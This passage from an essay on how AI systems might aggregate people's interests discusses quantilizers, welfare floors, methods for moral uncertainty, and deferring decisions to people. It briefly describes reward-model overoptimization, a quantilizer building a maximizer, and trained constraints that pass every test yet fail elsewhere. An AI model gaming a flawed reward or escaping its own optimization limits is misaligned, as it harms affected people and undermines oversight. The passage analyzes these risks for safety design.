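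Ord acknowledges that a trade can make the world worse by the standards of people outside it, but he expects trades to help outsiders more often than they harm them. That seems reasonable for donations to Oxfam, but less reassuring when a few groups divide the universe, because anyone who objects to the result has to live with it everywhere. Giving outsiders a vote could create the opposite problem, since, as Forethought notes, a majority could ban things that matter enormously to a minority, even if the majority has little use for the resources itself.

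## Ways to make the choice of rule matter less

Following the wrong rule does little damage if its scores are always close to the right rule's. If both rules score options in the same units and their scores never differ by more than ε, the wrong rule can overrate its favourite by at most ε and underrate the best option by at most ε. Its favourite therefore falls at most 2ε short of the best option by the right rule. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proves this for any two ways of evaluating an AI's behaviour, but warns that an error that looks small on tested examples may be much larger for behaviour that optimization finds. One safeguard is to keep an AI's behaviour close to familiar examples.

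### Optimizing less hard

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an AI of this kind, called a quantilizer. Its designers choose a distribution of actions they trust, such as the actions people might take, weighted by how likely people are to take each one. The AI ranks these actions by its rule and picks one at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

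Let γ(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, and let c(a) be the harm it does, which is zero or more. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction q and scales up the rest by 1/q, so it never takes an action with a probability P(a) above γ(a)/q. It follows that

Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a)

An AI that picks from the top 10% therefore does at most 10 times the expected harm of the trusted distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% does at most 100 times. The proof works for any measure of harm, even one the designers never thought of. If an AI ranks plans by the sum of utilities when maximin is the right rule, the bound still applies to the harm done to the worst-off person.

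No other method scores higher than a quantilizer while guaranteeing the same limit on harm. If a method made some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the trusted distribution, all the harm might come from that action, and the guarantee would fail. A method that stays within this factor scores highest by making the top-ranked actions as likely as the factor allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

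Suppose an AI follows the utilitarian rule, and its trusted distribution consists of plans that officials might propose. Ordinary plans raise total welfare by 0 to 100 points, with every amount equally likely. One plan in 10,000 raises the total far more, but takes 1,000 points from a minority.

| Top fraction q | Chance of the extreme plan | Expected harm to the minority | Average gain if the plan is ordinary |
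|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no optimization) | 0.01% | 0.1 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1 | 95 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 10 | 99.5 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 100 | nearly 100 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 1,000 | |

Setting q at 0.1 gives most of the ordinary gains with little harm. Lowering q to 0.001 adds less than 5 points of ordinary gain but multiplies the expected harm by 100.

Standard training has no such limit. In an example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a language model originally gives a bad answer 2% of the time, and a flawed reward model scores that answer highest. With strong enough optimization, the language model gives the bad answer almost every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would give it at most 20% of the time.

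The limit applies to good outcomes too. If people would come up with a plan to end all disease once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose it at most once in ten million. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, the largest sum among a million options for three people was about 2,000 points, nearly all of it for one person. If the trusted distribution makes every option equally likely, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 gets an average sum of about 40. The worst-off person still typically gets about 1.2 points, while maximin would give them at least 10. Quantilizing can protect people from extreme harm, but it does little to prevent a loss of potential and may cause one.

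*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, and then asks where a trusted heap would come from. This is a serious difficulty for decisions that affect many people, because governments have often harmed minorities. A distribution based on what governments do would include that harm, and the quantilizer could multiply it by up to 1/q. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. In that case, the harm in the trusted distribution is already large.

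Choosing q is also hard. Lowering it seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly quite suddenly, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can locate that point in advance.

The bound weakens over a series of decisions. If an AI quantilizes three decisions separately with q = 0.1, a particular combination of actions can be 1,000 times as likely as in the trusted distribution. This doesn't matter if the harms of separate decisions add up, but it does if three steps that are harmless individually are dangerous together. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to choosing a whole policy for a sequence of decisions.

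A quantilizer might also build a maximizer to do its work. MIRI thinks it would avoid this if such delegation would be bizarre under the trusted distribution, while *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents. MIRI's answer depends on what people normally do, and it is no longer bizarre for an engineer to launch a powerful optimizer.

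### Floors on harm

Designers can also limit harm directly by setting a floor on everyone's welfare. In a 2026 study that compared several rules experimentally on the same data, Wojtowicz and colleagues also showed mathematically that maximizing a weighted sum of utilities with such a floor is equivalent to maximizing a different weighted sum, with extra weight for the people who would otherwise fall below the floor. In the hundred-unit example, where A gains 10 points from each unit and B and C each gain 1, a floor of 20 points has the same effect as multiplying B's and C's points by ten and using the floor to break the resulting tie.

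The level of the floor matters a great deal. Suppose again that A now has 20 units, B and C have 10 each, and nobody uses the other 60. With different floors, the utilitarian rule leads to these outcomes:

| Floor | A | B and C (each) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| What each person has now | 800 | 10 | 820 |
| What each would get on average from a random dictatorship | 333 | 33 | 400 |
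| The highest possible minimum | 48 | 48 | 143 |

The third row is the Nash outcome and the last is the maximin outcome, so choosing a floor can amount to choosing a rule. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest the last two floors. They also consider guaranteeing that nobody does worse than with a random choice between the options, or that nobody loses more than a fixed share of the most they could have gained.

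A floor that guarantees no one ends up worse off than they are now prevents the worst outcomes and requires only a modest sacrifice. It doesn't need a common scale because it compares each person only with themselves. But it preserves existing inequalities and allows A to take all the gains. A floor that guarantees everyone a fixed level avoids this but can use up a very large share of the resources. If the group includes D, who gains a hundredth of a point from each unit, guaranteeing D a single point takes all 100 units.

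Each equal rise in the floor lowers the total by at least as much as the one before. A developer could reduce this loss by protecting groups instead of individuals, but Wojtowicz and colleagues define a group's welfare as a weighted sum over its members, so one member could still lose everything if the others gained enough.

Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that floors concentrate power in whoever sets them. They reply that developers already distribute harm when they decide whose judgments to train on, and that an explicit floor at least gives people something to contest. They leave open who should set the floor. The people whom the unconstrained rule would harm have the strongest claim to a say, but they may be a small minority, and the majority could easily outvote them.

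Floors also have to work in practice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of rules that developers train instead of writing by hand, warns that constraints imposed as penalties during training may fail without anyone noticing. For example, developers of trained auctions penalize a design if bidders can gain by lying, but a weak search for profitable lies can miss violations that a stronger search finds. An AI trained to respect a floor on harm could similarly pass every test its developers devised and still break the floor in situations they hadn't examined.

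### Choosing among the rules

A designer who is unsure which rule is right could use several. One way is to multiply each rule's score for an option by the probability that the rule is right, add up the results, and pick the option with the highest total. Philosophers call this maximizing expected choiceworthiness. Another way, minimax regret, doesn't use the probabilities. The designer measures how far each option falls short of the best one under each rule, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

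Another option is the moral parliament described earlier, here with delegates for each rule in proportion to its probability. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) prefer a version in which the delegates negotiate believing that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This gives even a large party a reason to compromise with a small one. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. Newberry and Ord admit that real politicians would see through this trick, but imaginary delegates can be assumed to believe in the lottery.

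Suppose a designer gives the utilitarian rule a probability of 52% and maximin 48%. The options are four outcomes of the hundred-unit example, including the average of the other three. The first two columns of numbers give each outcome's score as a percentage of the best possible score by that rule:

| Outcome | Utilitarian score | Maximin score | Expected score | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
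| Utilitarian | 100 | 0 | 52.0 | 100 |
| Nash bargaining | 40 | 70 | 54.4 | 60 |
| Maximin | 14 | 100 | 55.4 | 86 |
| Average of the three | 51 | 57 | 53.9 | 49 |

Maximizing the expected score selects the maximin outcome, and minimax regret selects the average. In the parliament, a lottery without a deal would give the utilitarian delegates 59% of their best score on average. Neither compromise would give them that much, so both parties vote for their own favourites and the utilitarian outcome wins 52 to 48.

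The methods therefore disagree as widely as the original rules do. A designer could also assign probabilities to the three methods, but would then need another method to combine them.

The expected score also depends on the scale used for each rule. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* notes that the expected score is undefined unless theories can be compared quantitatively. If each rule's worst outcome on the list counts as 0 and its best as 100, the utilitarian outcome has the highest expected score. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that methods that avoid such comparisons can recommend a series of choices that is worse, by every theory's standards, than the opposite choices.

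In an example from Newberry and Ord, Kira is choosing dinner and is unsure which animals matter morally. She chooses pork pie if she follows the theory she thinks is most likely, and linguine with clams if she picks the dish most likely to be permissible. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness probably leads her to lentil curry, as does their parliament. Newberry and Ord also note that each method resembles a voting system, and that fully specifying the parliament may be about as hard as designing an ideal government.

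The disagreement can be milder in practice. Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* has six moral views divide a budget for infectious diseases. With equal representation, maximizing expected choiceworthiness gives slightly more than half of the money to vaccine projects, while maximin across the views gives more to antiviral drugs, which two of the views strongly favour. Two voting methods that can fund only one project both pick vaccine outreach. But these projects are all fairly ordinary and are assumed to have effects of similar size. The method matters more when a minority's view is more extreme. For example, some people may think no amount of income could compensate for a death. Rethink Priorities finds that they have very little influence under the population's median view, but could have much more under minimax or expected choiceworthiness.

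Minimax regret seems the best of the three for avoiding catastrophe, provided that the list includes a compromise. An average of the rules' optima is often available as one, as the mixing proof shows. But minimax regret ignores probabilities, so it would select the same outcome in the table even if the designer were 99% sure of the utilitarian rule. Someone also has to decide which rules to include, because even a rule that almost nobody accepts would count as much as the others.

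### Leaving the decision to people

Designers could avoid choosing a permanent rule by having the AI keep its effects reversible while people continue to decide. The value of waiting depends on how much worse the wrong rule would be. Suppose two rules are equally likely to be right, and following the wrong one achieves 10% of the best possible outcome. Choosing now achieves 55% on average. If more thought would eventually reveal the right rule, and each year of delay loses 1% of the best outcome, waiting is worthwhile if it takes less than 45 years. If the wrong rule would achieve 90%, choosing now achieves 95% on average, and waiting is worthwhile only if it takes less than 5 years.

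The calculation favors waiting, because it leaves out the possibility that people will still disagree about the right rule after 45 years. It also doesn't show who the delay would harm. For example, if an AI could cure a fatal disease now, some people would die of it in the meantime.

This drawback came up in a public dispute in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that some people at the AI company Anthropic think humanity should often hand authority to superintelligent systems, and that refusing could become unethical once AI is demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, and said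 society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency.

Amodei distinguishes between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as designing a cancer drug. This distinction suggests a way to make delay less harmful. An AI could design the drug, which is good under every rule, while people decide who gets it first. They could wait much longer to make decisions such as how to divide the galaxies, since those are harder to reverse and nobody's life depends on making them soon. But many urgent decisions, including who gets a scarce drug, still require a rule.

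A deeper objection is that any process for deciding is itself an aggregation rule. Amodei recalls proposing that AI could help citizens by aggregating their opinions and seeking compromise, in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. Such an AI would need an aggregation rule, and might favour the sum or the product just as an AI that made the decisions would. Purely human procedures aren't neutral either. If changing the rule takes a two-thirds vote, just over a third of the voters can preserve the status quo.

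Deferral is still useful, even though the objection is correct. When people use a procedure repeatedly, those it harms can object and others can learn from the result. Such a procedure also tends to make small changes to the present situation, and the rules agree more often about small changes. A strong optimizer that follows one rule to its optimum offers neither advantage.

Small changes can still add up to a large one. In the earlier series of votes, A, B and C moved from a nearly equal split to 2, 0 and 1 units in three steps. They could go back if the unused units were still there, but not if each step had destroyed them. The designers would therefore have to limit an AI's total irreversible effect as well as how much it can change in a single step. Even if one country or company waits, another can still make irreversible changes in the meantime.

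People also have to understand a decision well enough to know whether to reverse it. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years no human will understand finance, politics or science. People might then have full legal power to overrule an AI but not know when to use it.
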